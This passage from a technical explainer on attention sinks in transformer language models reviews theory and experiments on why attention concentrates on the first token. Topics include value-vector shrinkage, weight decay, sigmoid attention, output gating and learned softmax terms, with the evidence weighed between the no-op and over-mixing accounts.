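The score α grows slowly for two reasons. When u = e^α is large, the weight left on the other tokens is about M/u, and the remaining prediction error is proportional to that weight. A given increase in the score also shifts an amount of weight proportional to 1/u. The score therefore rises at a rate of about C/u², where C is a constant. Then u grows at a rate of about C/u, so u ≈ √(2Ct) and α is about ½ ln t plus a constant. Raising the BOS token's weight from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies u by about 10, so reaching 0.999 takes about 100 times as much training as reaching 0.99.

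The growth never stops completely, because softmax always leaves some weight on the other tokens. Su and colleagues give the same reason for the continued growth of extreme scores in trained transformers.

The second part fixes α at the same value for every attending symbol and lets β change. As training continues,

β(t) → (β̄(0) + e^(−α) B̄) · **1** − e^(−α) (M₁ξ₁, M₂ξ₂, …)

where β̄(0) is the average entry of β at the start, B̄ is the average of the products Mₖξₖ, and **1** is the vector of ones. When α is large, the terms with e^(−α) almost vanish, and every entry of β approaches β̄(0). If the 64 entries start as independent random numbers with mean 0, this shortens the vector about eightfold (√64).

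A value vector with equal entries raises every symbol's output score by the same amount, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the first part of the theorem holds for such a vector of any length. The value vector must be harmless for the attention score to grow, but it need not be short. It ends up short because its entries started with an average near zero. When Guo, Pai and colleagues also trained the feed-forward network in the simplified model, the BOS token's value vector settled at a substantial constant instead of approaching zero. It approached zero once they multiplied it by an additional trainable matrix. In a full transformer, later layers read what the head adds, so probably no long vector is completely harmless.

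The term with the minus sign cancels what the other tokens still contribute, so the ideal BOS value vector points partly opposite to the other tokens' value vectors. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found this pattern in the first token's value vector in Llama-3.1-8B.

The third part lists combinations at which training can stop:

α is the same for every attending symbol, and β = c · **1** − e^(−α) (M₁ξ₁, M₂ξ₂, …)

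All of these combinations minimize the error, for any α and any constant c. With α = 0, BOS gets no more attention than any other token, and a long value vector cancels the rest of the output. Guo, Pai and colleagues point out that the simplified task can therefore be solved perfectly without a sink. Models trained on the actual task still ended up with a large BOS score.

The first two parts also hold one side of the feedback fixed while the other changes, so the theorem does not prove that the sink and the small value develop together. The evidence for that comes from training the one-layer model. The model's prediction error was close to the minimum within 1,000 steps, but the BOS token's score kept rising and its value norm kept falling. Between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, the score's lead over other tokens grew roughly with the logarithm of time, as predicted. It then grew faster before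 leveling off at around 100,000 steps, which the theorem does not predict. The experiment used Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's gradient, while the theorem assumes plain gradient descent.

### Why cancellation is not enough on varied text

The solution without a sink probably also depends on the theorem's simplifying assumption that each symbol occurs equally often in every text, which lets one fixed vector cancel the other tokens' contributions. In real texts the counts vary, so a fixed vector cannot cancel the contributions in every text. A large BOS score works for any text because it shrinks all the other contributions.

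Ran-Milo proves that a sink is unavoidable in a related task where the tokens' content is drawn at random from a continuous distribution. Each text begins with a BOS token and has one trigger at a random position. The model must output the average of all the tokens so far except BOS at the trigger, and zero everywhere else. If a model with a single softmax attention layer makes a small enough error on this task, it must give BOS nearly all the attention at every position other than the trigger, with probability as close to 1 as desired.

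The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the head gives some ordinary token a sizable weight at a position where the output must be zero. The other tokens can't always cancel its contribution, because the output must also be zero in a shorter text without them, so its value vector must be close to zero. But if many different tokens had value vectors close to zero, the head couldn't distinguish them at the trigger, where it must output their average. Ordinary tokens must therefore keep distinct value vectors, so they must receive little attention when the head is not in use. BOS then receives almost all the attention, and its value vector must be short to keep the output near zero.

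The result is weaker for models with several layers, where at least one layer must have a sink at one or more of the positions where the output should be zero. The theorem also describes what an accurate model must look like but does not show that training will find one. In Ran-Milo's experiments, training did find one, and softmax models with one or two layers developed strong sinks on BOS.

Real heads rarely have to output exactly zero. Fesser and colleagues trained a model to multiply its attention update by a factor γ for certain marked tokens. A sink with a short value vector appeared even when γ was above zero, so that the model only had to shrink the update rather than remove it. The sink became stronger as γ approached zero.

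### The training of OLMo-7B

OLMo-7B is an open language model whose developers released copies from many stages of its training. Guo, Pai and colleagues examined copies taken every 500 steps up to step 10,000, then at wider intervals up to step 449,000. They used their short text about summer and winter, in which both the first token and a period act as sinks.

In layer 24, the two sinks' combined share of attention rose quickly at the start of training and then stayed between 90% and 100%. All tokens' value vectors became shorter at first, but those of the sinks shrank much further, mainly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The first token's score kept rising relative to other scores over the same period. Results were similar on 128 Wikipedia excerpts, except that only the first token's value vector became much shorter than the rest.

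The order of these changes fits the idea that a large attention weight shrinks the value vector. The theorem's specific growth rate has less support, since the rise in the score looked roughly logarithmic but Guo, Pai and colleagues list the comparison as inconclusive. A more distinctive prediction has better support. If α is the same for all attending symbols, different tokens should give the sink nearly the same score. When the researchers added 128 random tokens to the end of the test sentence, one at a time, the scores for the two sinks varied much less than those for other tokens.

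These are observations of a single model. The length of the first token's residual stream vector also increased steadily throughout training, and this growth could have contributed to both the sink and the small value. Showing that each one causes the other would require changing one of them during training.

OLMo also forms its sink without a BOS token, but in a one-layer toy model trained on Bigram-Backcopy without BOS, the first token was not a sink. Attention seemed to collect on triggers and delimiters instead. Mutual reinforcement can explain how an initial advantage grows, but the toy task does not explain why ordinary first tokens have that advantage.

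### Training time, data and learning rate

Sinks appear early in training. In Gu and colleagues' standard 60-million-parameter model, they emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000, and the sink rate kept rising. Kim and colleagues saw a sharp increase in attention to the first token in the middle and late layers of a model with the Pythia-410M design. Gating the attention output largely prevented this increase.

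The amount of distinct training text also affects whether a sink forms. Gu and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed and reduced the data from 5 billion tokens to as few as 50 million. With 50 or 100 million tokens, the sink rate stayed below 1%. These models began to memorize their data after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, but the sink rate was already negligible before then, so memorization does not seem to be the cause of the low rate.

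Slower training also produced fewer sinks, even when it lasted longer. In the runs below, Gu and colleagues lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and increased the number of steps in proportion:

| Learning rate | Steps | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 10,000 | 23.44% | 3.79 |
| 0.0004 | 20,000 | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| 0.0002 | 40,000 | 16.81% | 3.68 |
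| 0.0001 | 80,000 | 6.29% | 3.67 |

The model with the fewest sinks had the lowest loss. It also processed the most text, so its lower loss may not be due to having fewer sinks. But a small model can evidently learn to predict well while forming relatively few sinks.

### Weight decay and the optimizer

Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly toward zero at each training step. Gu and colleagues varied its strength and found that a moderate amount more than doubled the sink rate:

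| Weight decay | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.20% | 3.72 |
| 0.01 | 15.23% | 3.72 |
| 0.1 | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| 0.5 | 41.08% | 3.80 |
| 1.0 | 37.71% | 3.90 |
| 2.0 | 6.13% | 4.23 |
| 5.0 | 0.01% | 5.24 |

Sinks form without weight decay, so weight decay does not cause them. At 2.0 and above, weight decay interferes with learning in general, and the model loses both the sinks and much of its ability to predict text. Gu and colleagues did not test why moderate decay helps. It may shrink the parts of the value matrix that produce the first token's value vector, because the prediction error does little to maintain them.

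*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) found that massive activations rise to a peak during training, and that stronger weight decay makes this peak earlier and lower. The peak's height was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the decay strength, so raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 would lower it by a factor of about 2.2. But the same change more than doubled the sink rate in Gu and colleagues' models. The two papers trained different models, so the comparison is loose, but it agrees with the earlier evidence that stronger sinks do not require larger activations.

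The size of the activations also depends on the optimizer. Guo, Pai and colleagues replaced Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent in a three-layer model trained on Bigram-Backcopy. The sink remained, but the first token's residual stream vector no longer became unusually long. They suggest that as this vector grows, normalization makes the gradient for its length very small. Adam divides each gradient by its typical recent size, so even a tiny gradient can produce a full-sized step if it keeps pointing the same way. McClendon and colleagues measured this effect in Pythia-410M and found that without Adam's rescaling, the forces maintaining the largest activations would have been far too weak to counteract weight decay.

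### A learned key with a fixed value

If heads need somewhere to put unused attention, a sink built into the model should replace the one on the first token. Gu and colleagues tested this by adding a learned key to every head, paired with a value vector fixed at zero. The key belongs to no token, and every position can attend to it. They compared it with several other additions:

| Addition | Sink rate on the addition | Sink rate on the first token | Validation loss |
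|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Learned token at the start of every text | 74.12% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| Learned key and learned value | 72.76% | 0.04% | 3.72 |
| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 73.34% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| Learned value without a key | | 17.53% | 3.73 |

The sink moved entirely to the key with a zero value, and the model predicted text as well as before. This key adds nothing to the output, so it only reduces the weights of the other tokens. Adding a learned value without a key changed almost nothing, because without a key it could not receive the unused attention.

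The built-in sink was also about four times as common as the ordinary one. Many heads that did not use the first token as a sink evidently used a better one when it was available. Even a key with only one trainable entry and zeros elsewhere acted as a sink in 32.18% of heads.

Gu and colleagues then gave the added key a value vector that was fixed but no longer zero. They tried two directions, one with a single nonzero entry and one with all entries equal, and varied the L2 norm:

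| Norm of the fixed value | Single entry: added key | Single entry: first token | Equal entries: added key | Equal entries: first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.34% | 0.00% | 73.34% | 0.00% |
| 1 | 70.03% | 0.06% | 69.74% | 2.15% |
| 5 | 44.43% | 3.71% | 27.99% | 5.93% |
| 20 | 1.51% | 25.88% | 0.00% | 11.21% |

As the fixed value vector became longer, heads stopped using the added key, and the sink returned to the first token. The key was still trainable, so the heads could have kept attending to it, but at a weight of 0.8, a value vector of length 20 adds a vector of length 16 to the head's output at every position. Training can shorten the first token's value vector but not the fixed one. Massive activations returned along with the first-token sink, and the loss stayed between 3.71 and 3.73 throughout.

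This is the most direct evidence that an ordinary sink needs a short value vector, because the experiment changed the length and observed where the attention went. However, the norms apply before the output matrix, which could have learned to ignore the fixed direction. For a single entry, each head would then have lost one of its 96 value dimensions. The models mostly moved the sink instead, although the differences between the two directions suggest that length before the output matrix is not the only factor.

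The experiments used models of 60 million parameters, but larger models can also use a built-in sink. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) reports that a released model has a learned term in the softmax denominator, which takes up 34% of the attention in the full-attention layers.

### Attention without normalization

The feedback between score and value starts because a head's attention weights must add up to a fixed total. Without this rule, a head with nothing useful to add to the output could set all its weights close to zero. Sigmoid attention allows this because it applies σ, the function in the implicit gate formula, to each score separately, without dividing by the sum.

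Gu and colleagues trained models with and without this division. For attention without normalization, they divided the weights by their sum afterward, only to calculate the sink rate:

| Attention weights | Normalized in the model | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (softmax) | Yes | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | Yes | 30.24% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid | No | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| ELU plus one | No | 0.80% | 3.69 |

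ELU plus one, like the sigmoid, is always positive. The two sigmoid models are the most useful comparison because they differ only in whether they use normalization. The sink was more common in the normalized model than under softmax, but it almost disappeared in the model without normalization. Changing the learning rate or weight decay did not bring it back, and the sink rate stayed below 1% in every run of this size without normalization.

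Sinks can form even when the attention weights sum to a total other than 1. When Gu and colleagues made the softmax weights sum to 0.2, the sink rate fell to 9.41%, and with a sum of 2 it rose to 29.10%. They show that changing the sum is equivalent to rescaling the value or output matrix, so heads still have to divide a fixed amount of attention. Ran-Milo's proof applies whenever the total stays above some positive minimum, provided that adding a token never raises the weights of the others.

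The pressure arises only if the weights are also nonnegative. In one of Gu and colleagues' variants, a small network computed weights that could be negative. This variant had a sink rate of only 0.19% even with a form of normalization, although its loss was higher, at 3.85. Negative weights let a head subtract one token's contribution from another's, so it can produce an output with a small norm without a special token.

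Unlike sigmoid attention, ReLU attention gives every negative score a weight of exactly zero. Guo, Pai and colleagues used it as a control in the toy task. The model reached the lowest possible error after about 200 steps, but the BOS token's score did not rise and its value vector did not shrink. Ran-Milo proves that ReLU attention can solve the trigger task perfectly with no attention to BOS, and models trained with it formed no sink.

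These controls show that, in the models tested, the large weight and the short value need normalization to develop, but they do not isolate the feedback as the reason. Normalization also makes each head's output an average, which is what makes the first position stand out. Without normalization, the output is a sum that tends to grow with the number of tokens, so the first token differs from later ones in another way. Removing normalization may therefore prevent the sink both by removing the need for one and by changing how heads could distinguish the first token.

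The largest test of sigmoid attention used models with one billion parameters. The sink rate was 45.11% with softmax attention and 2.46% with unnormalized sigmoid attention, and the sigmoid model had no massive activations. It also remained stable when Gu and colleagues trained it further on about 200,000 conversations. But its validation loss was slightly higher than the softmax model's (3.10 compared with 3.07), whereas at 60 million parameters the sigmoid model's loss was slightly lower. Two sizes are too few to tell whether this gap would keep growing. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model with a measured sink, has about 400 times as many parameters as the billion-parameter models, and these experiments don't show whether a model of that size could do without normalization and still predict text as well.

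## What heads gain by attending to the first token

Researchers have proposed two main explanations of how attending to the first token helps a model. According to the no-op account, it gives a head a harmless default for inputs where the head has nothing useful to add. According to the over-mixing account, it keeps the vectors at different positions from becoming too similar as they pass through many layers.

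On both accounts, a head adds little to the residual stream while it attends to the first token. If the no-op account is right, how much a head attends to the first token should depend on the text, because the same head can be useful for one input and useless for another. If the over-mixing account is right, it should depend mainly on the model's size and the length of the texts it was trained on.

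### Heads that switch between active and dormant

Guo, Pai and colleagues call a head active at a token if it adds a lot to the residual stream there, and dormant if it adds very little. They looked for heads in Llama-2-7B that are active on some kinds of text and dormant on others. Their clearest example is head 25 in layer 16 (counting both from 0), which attends mostly to the first token on Wikipedia articles but to other tokens on code from GitHub.

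Guo, Pai and colleagues then set the head's values to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted each kind of text. Predictions became much worse on code but hardly changed on Wikipedia. This is stronger evidence than the attention pattern alone, because if the dormant head had been adding a useful constant vector on Wikipedia, zeroing its values would have removed that vector and made predictions worse. They chose this head because the condition that activates it is easy to interpret. They report that many other heads also change with the context, often under less obvious conditions.

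Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and to the BOS token otherwise. In the text they plotted, the apostrophe has the largest value norm and the BOS token has the smallest, so the head adds a long vector when it attends to the apostrophe and a very short one when it attends to the BOS token. The apostrophe plays the same role as a trigger in the Bigram-Backcopy task.

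Barbero and colleagues expect such switching to fail in texts much longer than those used in training, because the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores has an upper limit. If one token scores 10 higher than each of 1,000 others, it receives 96% of the attention, but with a million others it receives only 2%. This limit also applies when the head attends to the BOS token.

Some heads are dormant on almost every text. The no-op account explains these less well, because a head that is never useful doesn't need a default for particular inputs. Such a head may be unused capacity. Fu and colleagues measured how active each head is by averaging its gate, which for an ordinary head is 1 minus the attention weight on the first token. In Llama-3.1-8B, a few heads had high averages and many had very low ones. In a two-billion-parameter model they trained, largely the same heads were active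 on every dataset.

An experiment by Fu and colleagues supports this interpretation. During training, they penalized large differences in activity between heads in the same layer. The penalty raised the average benchmark score in all nine comparisons, by 0.15 to 1.40 percentage points. Some heads therefore seem to be dormant more often than is good for the model.

### How averaging makes tokens alike

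An attention head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, and repeated averaging makes tokens more alike. If every layer moved each token's vector 10% of the way toward the average of all tokens, the differences between tokens would shrink to 3% of their original size after 32 layers, the depth of Llama 3.1 8B, and to about two millionths after 126 layers, the depth of the 405B model. If every layer moved them only 1% of the way, 72% of the differences would remain after 32 layers and 28% after 126. Real models lose differences more slowly because the residual stream preserves each token's own vector and the feed-forward networks can create new differences.

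Barbero and colleagues distinguish two forms of this loss. In rank collapse, the vectors of all tokens come close to their average, which is mainly a problem of depth. In representational collapse, the vectors of the last two tokens become nearly identical as the text before them grows. Rank collapse implies representational collapse, because two vectors close to the average are also close to each other.

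To measure mixing, they ask how strongly the final vector at position t reacts to a small change in the initial vector of token p. If the model has L layers, this sensitivity is at most

‖∂xₜ / ∂xₚ‖ ≤ Cᴸ · Σ w₁ w₂ ⋯ w_L, summed over all paths from p to t

A path has one step per layer. In each step, the change either stays at its position through the residual stream or moves to a later position through attention. The weight w of a step from position j to position i is the sum of the attention weights aᵢⱼ over all heads, plus 1 if i = j. (The printed theorem divides this 1 by the number of heads, but its proof does not.) The constant C limits how much any layer can magnify a change.

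In a model with two layers and one head per layer, a change to token 2 can reach position 3 by several paths. If attention is spread evenly, the sum over these paths is 0.94. If every position after the first gives 90% of its attention to the first token and spreads the rest evenly, the sum falls to 0.11.

Under this formula, a sink moves sensitivity from the other tokens to the first without lowering the model's total sensitivity. The sum over all tokens p is the same for every attention pattern, because the step weights into any position always add up to the number of heads plus 1. The shift is harmless if the first token is a BOS token, which never changes. If the first token is an ordinary word, its vectors in most layers are still nearly the same whichever word it is.

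The total also grows with the number of layers and heads. Barbero and colleagues therefore expected larger models to need stronger sinks, and sink rates do rise with model size in the Llama 3.1 family.

The formula gives only an upper limit, so a higher value does not prove that the model is more sensitive. It also treats the attention weights as fixed, ignoring derivatives through the softmax. In a real model, changing a word also changes its key and query, and therefore the weights. This omission may matter less in heads with a strong sink, because ordinary tokens get little weight there. An ordinary token's weight a changes with its score at the rate a(1 − a), which is small when a is small.

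The formula also doesn't explain why the first token's value vector is short. Fesser and colleagues point out that adding the same vector to every position leaves the differences between positions unchanged. A first token with a long but constant value vector could therefore slow mixing just as well. The no-op account does explain the short vector, because a dormant head's output has to be small.

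### Changing one word in Gemma 7B

Barbero and colleagues tested the over-mixing account on a paragraph about Shakespeare. They replaced "greatest" with "best", which kept the number of tokens the same, and compared the vectors at every layer and position before and after the change. The change had a limited effect on other tokens when the BOS token was present, but the effect was much larger and spread further when it was removed. Removing the BOS token also made attention smoother in the four heads they plotted.

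They also asked Gemma 7B to add up lists of numbers of increasing length and measured how far the final vectors were from their average. The vectors were further apart with the BOS token than without it, and the gap grew with the length of the prompt. However, this measure also increases if the vectors simply become longer.

Removing the BOS token is an unfair test of a model that always had one in training. Doing so ruined the predictions of a small model that Barbero and colleagues trained this way, so some of the extra spread in Gemma 7B could come from a general breakdown.

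The result also fits both accounts. Without the sink, dormant heads start copying information between positions, so a changed word should affect more tokens, whatever made those heads dormant. A better test would use a model that works well without BOS. Barbero and colleagues trained one such model with BOS before each document, and when BOS was removed, it lost part of its sink but predicted text almost as well.

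### Training with short and long texts

Barbero and colleagues also trained models with about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths. Every model processed 5 billion tokens, with the same number per training step. Models trained on texts of 128 tokens formed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts formed many more. All models reached similar validation losses.

This is the best evidence for the over-mixing account, because it does not depend on deleting anything from a trained model. The result does not obviously follow from the no-op account, since a head will often have nothing useful to add even in a text of 128 tokens.

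Another of their comparisons also suggests that the sink rate is higher when more text is available. Without BOS tokens, a model that could attend across document boundaries had a sink rate of 65.15% and a loss of 2.70. When each token could attend only within its own document, and so usually had less text available, the sink rate was 28.23% and the loss was 2.67. But placing a BOS token before each document raised the latter rate to 83.33% with the same loss, so the amount of available text is not the only influence.

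Barbero and colleagues see the similar losses as a sign that capable models may need sinks when trained on long texts. The losses cannot establish this, because every model trained on long texts was free to form sinks. Testing the claim requires a model that trains on long texts without forming a sink.

### Gating the attention output

One way to prevent the sink is to give heads another means of producing a small output. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's output by a learned gate:

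o′ᵢ = oᵢ ⊙ σ(xᵢW)

Here oᵢ is the head's output at position i before the output matrix is applied, xᵢ is the normalized residual stream at that position, and W is a learned matrix. The function σ maps each entry of the product of W and xᵢ to a gate value between 0 and 1. If the gate values are close to 0, the head adds almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to.

Qiu and colleagues trained models with 15 billion parameters, of which 2.54 billion are active for any one token, on 400 billion tokens. They measured the average share of attention on the first token, which is different from the sink rate:

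| Gate | Average gate value | First-token attention | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| One value per entry of the output | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One value per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Same values for all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| Applied to the value vectors | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Learned but the same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
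| Never below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The sink nearly disappears only when each head has its own gate, the gate depends on the attending position, and it can close almost completely. A head needs these conditions to be active at one position and inactive at another, so the results strongly support the no-op account. A gate on the value vectors can shrink a token's value vector, but only by the same amount for every position that attends to that token. Qiu and colleagues write that this gate does not reduce attention to the first token, although they report a drop from 46.7% to 29.7%.

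The gate that is the same for every input left most of the sink in place. Ordinary models also form sinks, even though they could scale down their heads' outputs everywhere, without a gate, by using smaller value or output matrices. Models therefore seem to need outputs that are small at some positions and large at others, not just less mixing everywhere.

The improvement in perplexity is weaker evidence that sinks are harmful, because perplexity also improved with gates that left a sink in place. Sharing the gate across heads left 30.1% of the attention on the first token but achieved 85% of the improvement, and the gate that never falls below 0.5 left the sink almost unchanged but achieved nearly half. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to nonlinearity. Without a gate, the value and output matrices act as a single linear map, and a nonlinear step between them lets the model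 compute more. Applying RMSNorm to each head's output, which also adds a nonlinear step, lowered perplexity to 5.847.

The improvement was smaller in a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Qiu and colleagues narrowed the gated model's feed-forward networks to keep the number of parameters equal, and perplexity fell from 6.180 to 6.130. Gating also made training more stable. In one setup with a high learning rate, the model without a gate failed to train, while the gated model trained normally.

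### Long texts without a sink

Qiu and colleagues trained models with and without a gate further on texts of 32,000 tokens. They then extended both to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, a method that changes the rotary embedding. The scores below are percentages on Ruler:

| Model | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate, before YaRN | 88.89 | 79.50 | | |
| Gate, before YaRN | 90.56 | 79.77 | | |
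| No gate, after YaRN | 82.90 | 37.94 | 37.51 | 31.65 |
| Gate, after YaRN | 88.13 | 72.88 | 66.60 | 58.82 |

The two models score about the same within the length used in training. This contradicts the claim by Barbero and colleagues that sinks are necessary for learning to use long contexts. But the sink seems to be a disadvantage when the position encoding changes after training. Qiu and colleagues hypothesize that the sink depends on finely tuned attention scores, which YaRN disturbs, while the gate does not use those scores.

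The over-mixing account can still be right about the underlying problem, because a gate also limits how much information heads move between positions. Kim and colleagues compared attention outputs before and after the gate in a one-billion-parameter model. Before the gate, a few patterns across positions dominated the output, and the strongest often matched the attention weights on sink tokens. After the gate, the variation was spread over more patterns. The gate retained 74.0% of the standardized variance in the patterns associated with sinks, compared with 94.5% in the others.

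The gate therefore makes positions more distinct, as the over-mixing account requires. However, the comparison is between two points in the same gated model, so it does not show that positions in this model are more distinct than in an ordinary model with a sink.

### A learned term in the softmax

Another design changes the softmax. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, every head has a learned number b, which adds a term to the denominator:

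aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σ exp(sᵢₘ)), summed over all m ≤ i

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), adding a learned term, exp(b), to the softmax denominator allows a head to pay no attention to any token. The term acts like an extra token with score b and a value vector of zero. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) uses the same formula and starts b at zero, so each head begins with softmax-off-by-one, and training then adjusts b.

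Suppose b is 4 and a head can attend to three tokens with scores of 1, 0 and 0. The three tokens together receive 8% of the attention, and the learned term takes the rest. If the first score rises to 8, the tokens receive 98%. A fixed b can therefore keep a head dormant until some token matches well. But unlike a real first token's score, b does not depend on the query, so a head cannot use it to respond differently at two positions where the other tokens have the same scores.

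OpenAI's description of the architecture includes no comparison with and without the term. The Chinese company Xiaomi made one before using the same design in MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes test models with 32 billion parameters trained on 250 billion tokens. One used full attention in every layer. The others combined full attention with sliding windows of 128 tokens:

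| Model | MMLU | BBH | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 57.3 | 54.7 | 53.2 | 34.2 | 9.5 |
| Windows, no learned term | 54.9 | 52.4 | 52.8 | 36.9 | 8.9 |
| Windows with learned term | 58.3 | 56.1 | 53.7 | 36.9 | 10.3 |

The two models with windows differ only in the learned term, which raised scores on four of the five benchmarks by up to 3.7 points. A likely reason is that most positions in a window layer cannot attend to the first token, so their heads need another way to stay dormant. Both models were trained from scratch, so the comparison avoids the problem of deleting a token that a model has learned to rely on.

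The result fits the no-op account somewhat better. A 128-token window limits how much a layer can mix, and models trained on texts of that length formed almost no sinks. But information can still travel further through many window layers and the full-attention layers between them, so over-mixing could also contribute.

### First-token sinks that remain

A learned term does not always replace the first token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the term took most of the unused attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. Perplexity did not improve clearly or consistently, so the developers left the term out of their final design. Fu and colleagues note that the first token can still receive substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, which also has a learned term. Heads that still attend to the first token may need a score that varies with the query,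 which the first token can provide.

Some released models also use gates. Fu and colleagues list Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6, but Yang and Song found that Qwen3.6-27B still forms first-token sinks in some layers. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model with gates in its 24 global attention layers. Its other 69 layers use linear attention, which stores the text in a memory of fixed size. The Kimi K3 report includes benchmark scores for texts of up to a million tokens but no measurements of the sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms* also tested gates in its own models, which had only about one million parameters, and did not reproduce the large drop in first-token attention.

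Fesser and colleagues found that gating in image models eliminated sinks with short value vectors but increased the number of sinks with value vectors of ordinary length. This second kind of sink adds a shared vector to many positions. The no-op account predicts that the first kind would disappear, because a gate replaces a sink only as a way to add nothing.

### The cost of losing the sink

Fu and colleagues compared ordinary attention, a learned term and a gate in models trained from scratch. Bits per byte measures prediction error, so lower is better. The benchmark score is the average of ten tests:

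| Parameters | Measure | Ordinary | Learned term | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Bits per byte | 0.8152 | 0.8123 | 0.8176 |
| | Benchmarks | 39.54 | 40.31 | 40.43 |
| 1 billion | Bits per byte | 0.7591 | 0.7583 | 0.7572 |
| | Benchmarks | 42.59 | 43.27 | 42.69 |
| 2 billion | Bits per byte | 0.7243 | 0.7226 | 0.7232 |
| | Benchmarks | 45.46 | 46.35 | 46.30 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that both alternatives consistently outperform ordinary attention, but the differences are small. The gated model with 0.6 billion parameters has a slightly higher prediction error than the ordinary one. At one billion parameters, the learned term's whole benchmark gain comes from a single yes-or-no test. The results are still good evidence that a model loses little or nothing without a first-token sink if its heads have another way to stay dormant.

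The sink may also have a small drawback. Fu and colleagues plotted queries and keys in several models. In those with ordinary attention, the queries clustered near the first token's key, and the other keys lay far from it. They argue that this leaves less room to distinguish between the other tokens. However, the plots show only two dimensions, and the small differences in the table suggest that any such drawback is modest at these sizes.

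Fu and colleagues found that many heads remain mostly inactive in GPT-OSS-20B, which has a learned term, and Qwen3-Next, which has a gate, as well as in Llama-3.1-8B, which has neither. Attending to the first token therefore gives heads the ability to add almost nothing to the output, which other mechanisms can also provide.

This favors the no-op account of why individual heads attend to the first token. Over-mixing may still be one reason why adding nothing is so often useful, as the experiments with different text lengths suggest. Researchers could test this in gated models without removing a token. If over-mixing matters, gates should be closed more often in models trained on longer texts.
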